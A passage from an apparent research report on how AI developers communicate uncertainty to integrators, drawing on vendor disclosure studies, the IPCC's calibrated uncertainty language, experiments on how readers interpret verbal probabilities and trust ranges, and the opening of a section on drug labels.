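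Nabla kept growing after the publicity. It counted 45,000 clinicians as users in October 2024 and, by Lebrun's account, 85,000 in June 2025. In February 2026 Nabla (2026) announced that M Health Fairview, an American health system, would use its assistant throughout the organisation. Nabla later put the number of clinicians at more than 100,000 in a press release. These figures do not show whether hospitals examined the safeguards and found them adequate or never asked about them.

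### What vendors tell public agencies

One recent study examined a larger group of buyers. The GovAI Coalition, an association of more than 600 American public agencies, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. The vendor and the agency are both integrators, since the vendor often builds on somebody else's model and the agency puts the product to use.

For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets from 1 to 3 on several subjects and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from agencies. On intended use and context, 16 of the 39 sheets received the top score. But 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Others gave a number with no way to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Asked on the form about conditions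 in which its product performs poorly, one vendor replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case".

An agency cannot compare two products on that basis. The interviews suggest that agencies got more out of the sheets when they used them to start a conversation. One official described a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship" because the agency had made clear that the questions were not a trap. The vendor's answers were imperfect, but the two sides could work on them together. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend this approach and advise agencies to judge quality through trials or independent audits. If a vendor told the insurer that accuracy "depends on the use case", the software team could send back 200 handwritten letters and ask for the error rate on them.

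Vendors gave two main reasons for withholding information. They expected anything they wrote to a public body to be released under freedom of information laws and read by competitors. One said it would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Others did not have the information themselves, because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4. Vendors therefore often cannot answer an agency's questions about training data, and information missing from the developer's documentation is also missing from everyone else's.

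Competition seems to matter less to people who share models freely. In the survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 64% of the Hugging Face developers who answered said that time pressure always or often kept their documentation incomplete, while 13% said the same of competitive concerns. Promising confidentiality might therefore persuade a vendor to disclose more, but it would do little to help a developer who lacks the time to write a model card.

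### When documents leave integrators unsure

The same survey asked 95 software developers who reuse models what worried them most. About 42% listed among their top three concerns performance that does not match the published claims, and 32% named incomplete or unclear documentation. Of those who rated documentation, 38% called it critical to choosing a model, slightly fewer than said the same of model size. When documentation was inadequate, some tested the model themselves or abandoned it, and one respondent would keep such a model only as an experimental baseline.

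Such habits give developers some reason to write better cards, because they can lose users by leaving information out. But a company that has already built a product around a model can't switch so easily. The survey also recorded only what people said they usually do, not what they did. Only about 5% of the people invited to this part of the survey replied, and they may care more about documentation than those who didn't.

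Records of actual problems avoid that weakness. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, read 840 reports of bugs, questions and requests from 31 open-source projects that reuse models. They counted 915 separate difficulties, of which 115 concerned missing information or documentation. More than half of those were requests for guidance, such as how to use a custom model. Poor output was the most common single difficulty, with 106 cases.

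Reports that involved a model took 40 days on average to close, compared with 26 for other reports in the same projects. A few very slow cases may account for much of that gap, since the slowest took 1,260 days, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The projects also date from 2023 or earlier, and many worked with images. Even so, the study suggests that a warning before release could be more useful for a model than for ordinary software, because model problems found later take longer to fix.

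Integrators can test a model themselves when its documentation is unclear, but many struggle with that too. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, mostly through programming interfaces. One described public benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, trying the system informally and judging whether the answers felt right. These checks can expose an obvious fault in minutes, but they would probably miss an invented drug that appears in one note out of 500.

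Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements. One team measured how well its product's answers were supported by the customer's documents. A team member asked what they would do if the score was 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product for a bad score, but nobody would answer. Poor results are hard to act on partly because they can come from the instructions, the search system, the model or some combination of these. Another participant said that when such findings arrived late, colleagues released the product anyway and promised to deal with the problem later.

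The insurer's team could avoid some of this by agreeing on a response before it runs a test. It might decide that claims handlers will process all handwritten letters themselves if the model misreads more than 5% of handwritten amounts. The team would not need to know whether the scanner or the model was at fault. A warning from the developer could prompt the same decision if it identified handwriting as the problem.

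### How strong the direct evidence is

The evidence that integrators often lack usable information is fairly strong. Kuehnert and colleagues counted what was missing from actual documents, and their result agrees with the much larger analysis of model cards on Hugging Face. There is moderate evidence that integrators run their own tests when documents fall short, because several studies agree but rely mainly on self-reports.

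There is very little evidence on whether a better warning changes what an integrator does. Nabla is a single company, and nobody can observe what it would have built if OpenAI's card had included a rate or had not mentioned invented text. The interview studies have no comparison group either. None of the studies described here gave different caveats to different integrators and compared what they did next. The experiment that added model cards to Hugging Face comes closest, but it measured only downloads. The effects of drug-label warnings are easier to study because prescription records show what doctors did afterward.

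An experiment comparing types of warning would be simple to design. Researchers could give half of a group of integrators a general warning that a model may invent text, and the other half the same warning with details of how often this happens, an example and a short test. They would count how many teams in each half tested for invented text before releasing their products. If the more detailed warning raised the share that tested from 30% to 45%, the researchers would need about 160 teams in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

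Recruiting enough teams would be the hard part. At a response rate of 5%, researchers would have to invite more than 6,000 teams. A large developer already sends release notes to that many customers, so it could run the experiment on its own warnings.

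## How does the IPCC grade its uncertainty?

The IPCC grades its uncertainty with calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each word stands for a stated range of probability or a stated grade of evidence. By contrast, when Anthropic rates a risk as "low", or OpenAI writes that it cannot "rule out" an ability, readers have to guess what probability the company means.

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. About every seven years it recruits several hundred scientists for a new assessment, and the last full one cited about 60,000 references. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate, the effects of climate change on people and nature, and the ways to limit emissions. A glacier specialist and an economist may be writing for the same minister, who needs "likely" to mean the same thing in both chapters.

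The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) has four pages of rules, which set out three scales for grading uncertainty and explain when to use each.

### Evidence, confidence and likelihood

The IPCC first grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then separately grades agreement across the whole scientific community, not just among the people writing the chapter, as low, medium or high. The two grades can differ widely. Evidence can be robust while agreement is low if many good studies support rival explanations. Agreement can also be high when the evidence is limited to a few studies of a mechanism that everyone accepts.

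The second scale combines the grades for evidence and agreement into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both, but there is no formula, and two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. A level of confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only on subjects of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them.

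Likelihood, the third scale, does express probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely" are optional terms carried over from an earlier report. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. A reader who sees "likely" cannot tell whether it means about 70% or is a cautious description of something closer to 95%. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer authors to give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, whenever they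 know enough.

### When to give a probability, and when not to

A team first grades evidence and agreement, then asks whether they support a level of confidence, and only then whether it can give a probability. It can stop at any of these points. Where it should stop depends on how much it knows about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they should publish |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | Grades for evidence and agreement only |
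| Its direction, but not its size | A level of confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| Its order of magnitude | The same, with any assumptions that matter |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or a set of percentiles |

In the first case, IPCC authors give neither a probability nor a level of confidence. They should instead explain what governs the quantity and which indicators to watch. If the quantity could change in either direction, they should describe the conditions that would lead to each result. They must not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, because the phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%.

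Authors can also give probabilities for only some of the possible values. In 2007 the physical science group assessed how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It judged a figure between 2°C and 4.5°C likely, and one below 1.5°C very unlikely. It could not exclude values well above 4.5°C, but it put no probability on them. Readers could still work out an upper limit on that probability, since "likely" leaves at most about a one-in-three chance of a value outside the 2°C to 4.5°C range.

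IPCC authors should normally give a probability for an event, outcome or distribution only if their confidence is high or very high, and they need not then state the confidence level. A "very likely" with no stated confidence level in an IPCC report is therefore supposed to imply good evidence. System cards have no such convention, so readers cannot assume the same of a "2%" given on its own.

The chapter must always contain a "traceable account" of the evidence for a finding, the level of agreement and the reasoning that led to the finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion. Experts also tend to underestimate the chance that their whole picture of a system is wrong, and to stay too close to figures from earlier reports.

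### From climate models to a published sentence

The 2007 report's projections of global temperature illustrate how much judgement this takes. The authors wanted to say how much warmer the 2090s would be than the last two decades of the twentieth century if governments adopted no new climate policies. They had several kinds of evidence:

- Research centres around the world had run their large climate models on the same scenarios.
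- Other researchers had taken a single model and varied the physics inside it.
- Simpler, faster models had covered more possibilities.
- A few models included the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between the air, land and oceans.

Standard statistical methods gave a range for each line of evidence. The lines differed too much in quality and origin to be combined by formula, so the IPCC combined them by judgement. It chose a range from 40% below to 60% above the average of the large models, and called it likely. The range extends further upwards because, in the carbon cycle models, a warmer world would absorb less of the carbon dioxide people emit, which would warm it further.

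For the scenario with the highest emissions, the best estimate was 4.0°C. The summary for policymakers gave a likely range of 2.4°C to 6.4°C, which is the best estimate minus 40% and plus 60%. The word "likely" reflected expert judgment about all the models together, not the output of any one model. Readers could look up each line of evidence in the chapter and see why the top of the range was so high. The report came out three years before the guidance note, but it already followed the note's instructions for giving a range.

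The same report was less helpful about sea level. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's practice, recounts that the report's published range left out the possibility that ice sheets might start to flow rapidly into the sea. The report noted this omission, but an engineer using the range to set the height of a sea wall could easily have missed the caveat. The 2010 note urges authors to report on unlikely but severe outcomes, with numbers if they have them and otherwise in words.

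### Why there are three scales

In the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, only the physical science group used formal terms for uncertainty. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed a common system in a 2000 paper for the third assessment. They attached probabilities to their confidence scale, so "high confidence" meant a 67–95% chance. The physical science and impacts groups adopted the guidance in different ways, and the emissions group did not adopt it.

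By 2007 all three groups used calibrated language, but each preferred a different scale. The physical science group preferred likelihood because it had thousands of model runs to count. The impacts group preferred confidence. The emissions group used only evidence and agreement, because much of its subject is economic and political choices that nobody can sample. At the time, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance, which made it hard to distinguish from "likely".

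The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 after errors were found in the 2007 report. It recommended that all three groups adopt the emissions group's approach as the standard. It also advised against using the confidence scale to assign probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. The guidance note, finished that November, made evidence and agreement the starting point and removed the numbers from the confidence scale. It kept all three scales, so each group could continue to use familiar terms under a shared set of rules.

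### Do authors keep confidence and likelihood apart?

An IPCC report from 2019 states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year since 1979. This might mean that the authors, taking everything into account, put the chance at 90% or more. Or it might be the result of one statistical analysis, in which case readers don't know how much the authors trust that analysis.

The difference can change the term. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of some trend at 95%, but the authors see a one in four chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case they would call it an even bet. Their overall probability is

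0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 84%

The analysis supports "very likely", but the authors believe the finding is only "likely". The guidance avoids this problem in most cases because it calls for high confidence before authors use a likelihood term, but it doesn't specify which of the two probabilities they should report.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* draws on interviews with 14 people who had written or supported two special reports published in 2019, on land and on the oceans and ice. Most treated a likelihood as the output of a model, and confidence as their judgement of it. One thought "very confident" and "very likely" expressed much the same degree of trust. Even those who separated the two disagreed about whether to print both. One team had numerical projections for glaciers but published them with "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood, because the models were fairly simple.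 A member admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Only two of the 14 had worked on a physical science report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood most.

A larger survey found that IPCC authors did not keep the confidence and likelihood scales separate. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities best matched "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). Under the guidance, the level of confidence should not affect the range.

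| Phrase | Range in the guidance | Answers that fell within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

With medium confidence, the authors gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. The calculation above moves the same way, so their answers are sensible as beliefs about the climate, even though they break the rules of the vocabulary. The test was also strict, since an author who answered "60% to 80%" for "likely" counted as wrong, although the guidance calls the boundaries fuzzy. But even with high confidence, half the answers from these people who write the reports missed the official range. The results don't show whether ministers and journalists do any better.

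The survey also found that authors are reluctant to leave a grade blank. Under the guidance, they should not assign a level of confidence when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% of those who answered chose that option.

Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 13 (81%) said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. Some of the other respondents objected to the vocabulary itself, and one asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

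### What reaches the summary

Few ministers read a 2,000-page report. They read the summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming and in the two 2019 reports. The 2019 summaries contained about 11 terms a page, compared with an average of 4.3 in 2007. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the 2018 summary, and 94% and 98% in the 2019 ones. Grades for evidence and agreement had almost disappeared from the summaries, though they remained common in the chapters.

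Most low-certainty findings also never reached the summaries. IPCC authors told Janzwood that space was short and that summaries should present the firmest knowledge. One imagined how governments would react to a list of low-confidence statements: "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." The IPCC has a careful method for stating what it does not know, but most of the results stay in chapters that few policymakers open.

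Some authors added the uncertainty terms only after writing their sections. Most do IPCC work on top of their regular jobs, and several blamed inconsistent wording on lack of time. Authors also used "likely" in its everyday sense, as in a passage of the land report about changes in crop choice.

Delegates can also use the vocabulary to bargain over wording. When governments met in 2021 to approve the physical science summary, Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the word "dominant" because it was not a calibrated term, and to "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate. The authors defended the statement about human influence as a fact, which the guidance allows them to publish without a qualifier, and the meeting agreed on a version that named the atmosphere, ocean and land. *Uncertainty* describes such interventions as a way to slow the proceedings and raise doubts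 about statements that are hard to quantify. The delegates could do this without disputing the science because the IPCC's own rules gave them grounds to object.

### Is the IPCC revising the guidance?

The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its sixth assessment so that readers could compare the results with those of the fifth. Work on the seventh is under way, and there is no sign of a replacement for the note. The IPCC's (2025) paper on the scope of that assessment lists twelve topics that cut across the working groups, including finance and tipping points, but uncertainty language is not among them.

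The background paper for a February 2026 meeting in Reading, England, the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), still cites the 2010 note as the guidance in use. It says there is room for more detailed supplementary guidance on particular kinds of evidence, and points to GRADE, a system from medicine that marks down a body of evidence for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and unpublished results. Evidence is indirect when the studies examined something other than the case in question, such as tests on typed letters when an insurer's letters are handwritten.

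In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch and colleagues (2026) propose an updated framework for studies of climate policy. They argue that the present framework is hard to apply and that its confidence levels often rest on expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat.

The IPCC has not endorsed the background paper, and the meeting's mandate was to work within existing procedures. The IPCC has also agreed a 2026 workplan for the three working groups' reports. Authors have already started work, so the IPCC is more likely to issue extra advice alongside the old note than to replace it with a new system. The seventh assessment is due to end in late 2029, when the note will be 19 years old.

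### What AI developers could borrow

A developer could separate likelihood from confidence as the IPCC does, and could also decline to give probabilities for some questions. Suppose it knows that its model makes more errors on handwriting than on typed letters, but not how many more. An IPCC author in that position would say that handwriting produces more errors, give a level of confidence, and explain why the opposite result would be surprising. The insurer's software team could then send its handwritten letters to claims handlers first. A traceable account would be just as useful, because the team could see whether "medium confidence" was based on 2,000 scanned pages or on an engineer's experience with an earlier model.

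The grade for agreement is harder to transfer. In climate science it reflects the views of many independent research groups that publish their results. The developer is often the only organisation that has tested a new model thoroughly. If ten of its engineers agree after looking at the same internal test, their agreement still rests on one line of evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is closer to what the IPCC means by agreement, but few models get even one such review.

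Developers also have different incentives from IPCC authors, who have no product to sell. The IPCC publishes every outside comment on its drafts together with the authors' replies. A developer grades its own product, and a grade of "high confidence" in the product's safety can help sell it. Even the IPCC's summaries leave out most weak findings, and a company's marketing department would probably cut more.

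Climate findings also stay relevant for longer than findings about an AI model. In 1996 the IPCC wrote of a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2007 it said that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it stated human influence as a fact. Evidence could build up over those 25 years because every study was about the same planet. By contrast, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had replaced the model by November. Tests of the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one, so a developer's confidence in a finding can fall as soon as the model is replaced, even if nobody made a mistake. A grade would therefore need to name the model version it applies to.

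All readers of an IPCC report share one planet, but each integrator has its own instructions, tools and documents, so a developer's findings about a model may not hold for every integrator. The IPCC guidance partly addresses this problem with what it calls conditional findings. Authors can be highly confident that a certain rise in sea level would flood a city while remaining unsure whether the sea will rise that far, and they grade the two statements separately. A developer could likewise report with high confidence that its model misreads 2% of amounts on clean, typed pages. The developer cannot know how many of the insurer's letters are clean and typed, but the software team can count them.

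## Do readers understand graded words as their writers mean them?

A developer that borrowed the IPCC's vocabulary would still need its readers to know what the words mean. IPCC authors themselves often get the official ranges wrong, and a software team that opens a system card once has much less practice with them. Psychologists have tested how people interpret such statements when they only read them.

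### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. They were in four groups:

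- One group saw only the words.
- A second could open the IPCC's key at any time by clicking a button.
- A third saw the official range beside each term.
- A fourth saw a narrower range beside each term, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

The key made little difference. "Very likely" officially means above 90%, but only 3% of volunteers without the key and 6% of those with it gave a range entirely above 90%. The median best estimate was 86% in these two groups combined, and 90% in the two groups that saw numbers in the text.

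Readers did worse with low probabilities. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the first term meant a chance below one in three and the second a chance below one in ten. Numbers in the text lowered the medians to 24% and 17%. Part of the confusion over "unlikely" may come from the sentences themselves, because the researchers had reworded all three that used the term, turning two into double negatives.

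In 2014 Budescu's group published a much larger test, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the key available separately or with the official range beside each term. By the account of Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority understood "very likely" as the IPCC intended, and the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting, gives results from almost 11,000 valid responses:

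| Term | Official meaning | Estimates in the official range, key available separately | Estimates in the official range, numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |

In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. Suppose a developer tells the insurer that its model will "very likely" report a missing page, and means at least 90%. With 500 incomplete letters a month, the software team should expect at most 50 unreported cases. If it reads the phrase as 70%, it will expect 150 and plan for three times as much checking. The misreading would be more dangerous if the developer warned that the model will very likely fail on some kind of letter, because the team would think the failure less probable than the developer does.

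### Why a key on another page helps so little

Readers seldom look at the key that defines graded words. In the 2014 study, participants opened it only about one time in eight. An earlier American survey by the same group found that 21% of best estimates fell in the official range when respondents had no key, 19% when they had a separate key, and 30% when the numbers appeared beside the words.

Even readers who open the key have to remember on page 90 a definition they read on page 4, and use it instead of the everyday meaning of "very likely". Printing the numerical range beside the phrase each time means they don't have to look up or remember the definition. But even then, 63% of the estimates for "very likely" in the 2014 study fell outside the range printed in the sentence.

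Budescu partly blames the IPCC's definitions. The ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than people's ordinary use of the words. His group calculated new ranges from what Americans said they meant by the terms and applied them to the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Redefining the words to match ordinary use helped about as much as printing numbers beside them.

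Budescu also recommends ranges that do not overlap, and suggests that writers narrow a range when they know enough. The Illinois volunteers did notice when a range was narrower. When the text gave a narrow range for "very likely", each volunteer's own lowest and highest values were typically 11 points apart, compared with 23 when it gave the full official range.

A precise number does not help if the event is vague. The 2007 report called a "large abrupt transition" in Atlantic Ocean circulation very unlikely this century. Two readers could agree on the probability but imagine different transitions. A developer that writes "the model is unlikely (10–20%) to fail on complex letters" has the same problem until it defines "complex letters" and "fail".

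### The American intelligence scale

American intelligence agencies use a scale with milder ranges that do not overlap, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting this scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from real intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers meant.

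The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of the two ranges. If a participant reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span, an overlap of 53%.

| Where the numbers were | Average overlap | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
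| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a tooltip that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the participants who had a link opened the table, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight statements. About the same share said they had used the tooltip, even though the researchers had added instructions after a pilot in which only 4 of 12 people noticed it. Among participants who used these aids at least once, the overlap rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, well below the 66% for brackets. These participants chose to look, so they may have been more careful readers than the rest.

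Even without numbers, 59% of best estimates fell in the official range, far more than in the IPCC studies. The studies also differed in subject and participants, but the result is consistent with Budescu's view that a scale works better when it stays close to ordinary speech. For a system card, both sets of experiments support writing "unlikely (20–45%)" in the sentence rather than putting the range in a glossary at the back or behind a link.

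### Other languages

Translation adds another source of error. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) gave the IPCC's terms, without surrounding sentences or a key to their meanings, to 110 British and 84 Chinese psychology students, then to 80 people in a London park and 105 in a park in Jinan. In both Chinese samples, the median answer was 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely". British answers were closer to the official ranges for most terms, though only two of the 110 British students got all seven terms right. The IPCC's Chinese report had translated "unlikely" with a word that means "impossible", and about half of the Chinese students gave that word a probability of zero.

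Developers sell the same model in many countries, so readers of different languages could interpret the same warning differently. In the 2014 study, putting numbers beside the words also made readers of different languages agree more closely on what the words meant.

### Do professionals read the words better?

Most of these participants were lay people, whereas integrators employ engineers, lawyers and purchasing staff. There is less research on professional readers, and most of it comes from intelligence work.

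The best-known example is an anecdote from 1951, when American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement none of them had noticed.

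Training does not seem to remove the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases but varied as much as other people when the context changed. Readers also tend to infer a higher probability when the outcome is severe, so an engineer might read "unlikely" as a larger chance when it describes a payment with two extra zeros than when it describes a misplaced comma.

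Professionals can get used to putting numbers beside words for probability. A Canadian intelligence unit did this from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Alan Barnes, who led the effort, reported that analysts resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but later accepted them and paid more attention to their judgements. This is one manager's account of his own project, with no comparison group.

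An experiment by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, published in 2017, is more informative because it measured decisions. They showed national security professionals assessments of proposed actions that expressed probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, so a developer's engineers might need practice before they publish numerical estimates.

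None of these studies tested people who build products on AI models. Engineers may do better than the public, since people who were good with numbers followed the intelligence scale somewhat more closely. But the findings on weather forecasters are a reason not to assume so.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may still fear that customers will trust it less if it publishes a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The unemployment text put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there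 was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across all three topics, readers' average trust in the figures, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.5 when the report gave no uncertainty, 4.3 when it gave a range and 3.5 when it described the uncertainty in words. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged about 4.6 in the first two groups and 4.2 in the third. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

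The range also gave readers more information than the words did, so the comparison did not test numbers against words alone. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 1% or 50%, and a reader told only that can reasonably trust the figure less. Either way, a developer that has measured an interval of 1.3% to 3.1% should print it rather than "results may vary".

Adding the word "estimated" to a figure did not reduce trust, but it also did not make readers think the figure was less certain. A developer that writes "an estimated 2% of amounts" has therefore probably not conveyed any uncertainty to its readers.

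The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers already trusted the statisticians, scoring them above 5 out of 7. A company describing its own product may start with less trust.

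Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested statements about COVID-19 on 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12. In a second study of 2,309 British people, a range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, whether the figure was for current deaths or a forecast. A forecast is closer to what an integrator needs from a developer.

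*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the 28 used invented situations with no real communicator, so they do not show how customers would react to a supplier they know. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that the effect depended on the type of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it slightly.

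An average near zero can hide opposite reactions. In older studies that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed in 2019, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Who states the limitation may matter too. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists themselves pointed out the limits of their work.

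Developers who don't state their uncertainty can also lose trust later. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, describes an experiment with 800 people in which an invented health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, a finding that later changed. Participants lost less trust in the authority if it had stated its uncertainty at the start. Developers often have to revise their findings too, as OpenAI did when it corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores a few weeks after launch.

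However, more trust is not always the right goal. If the developer's figure for handwriting is a guess based on printed invoices, a warning should make the insurer trust that figure less.

### "Low confidence" and "unknown"

Putting numbers beside graded words helps only when the developer has numbers to give. Many of the statements an integrator needs are about weak or missing evidence, and few experiments have tested how people interpret such statements.

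*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest evidence, from three studies of 6,489 British people. In the first study, participants read that 8 in 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 were expected to die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, because experts disagreed or data were lacking. The later studies added two labels, one for high-quality evidence and one for evidence whose quality might be either high or low.

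Participants who saw a "low" label trusted the figure less and were less inclined to base decisions on it. Participants reacted in much the same way when the quality of the evidence was unknown. The effects were small. In the first study, the wording explained about 1.5% of the variation in trust and 0.8% of the variation in intended use. Giving a reason for the label made no difference.

A "high" label had no significant effect compared with no label, so readers seem to treat an unlabelled claim much as they treat a well-supported one. If integrators do the same, a developer that omits its grades will get the benefit of "high confidence" without justifying it, while one that honestly writes "low confidence" will lose some trust. This gives developers another reason to leave grades out, and integrators a reason to ask for them.

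Trials in Norway and the United States also measured what people intended to do. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, participants read about a trial of wearing glasses to avoid COVID-19. Either a plain statement that the evidence was uncertain or a margin of error made them less likely to say they would wear glasses.

A developer can't infer from either result what an integrator would do, because the participants reported intentions about their own health and nobody checked their behaviour. Lower intended use could also mean two different things in a company. If the developer wrote "we have not tested this model on handwriting", the insurer's software team might abandon the model, or it might keep using the model for typed letters and run a trial on 600 handwritten ones. In both cases the team would rely less on the developer's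 figure, but it would learn whether the model can read handwriting only if it ran the trial.

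## How do drug labels state what is unknown, and do prescribers act on it?

Researchers have evidence of what readers of drug warnings did, as well as what they intended to do. The warnings also follow a common format. Every American prescription drug has a label, a long document in which the manufacturer tells prescribers what its trials found and, under fixed headings, what nobody has studied.

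### What a label contains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text of the label together with the drug. Federal regulations (eCFR) fix the headings and their order, beginning with a summary called "Highlights". *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points out that trial results on benefits appear in section 14 of 17, and the safety data are in a different section.

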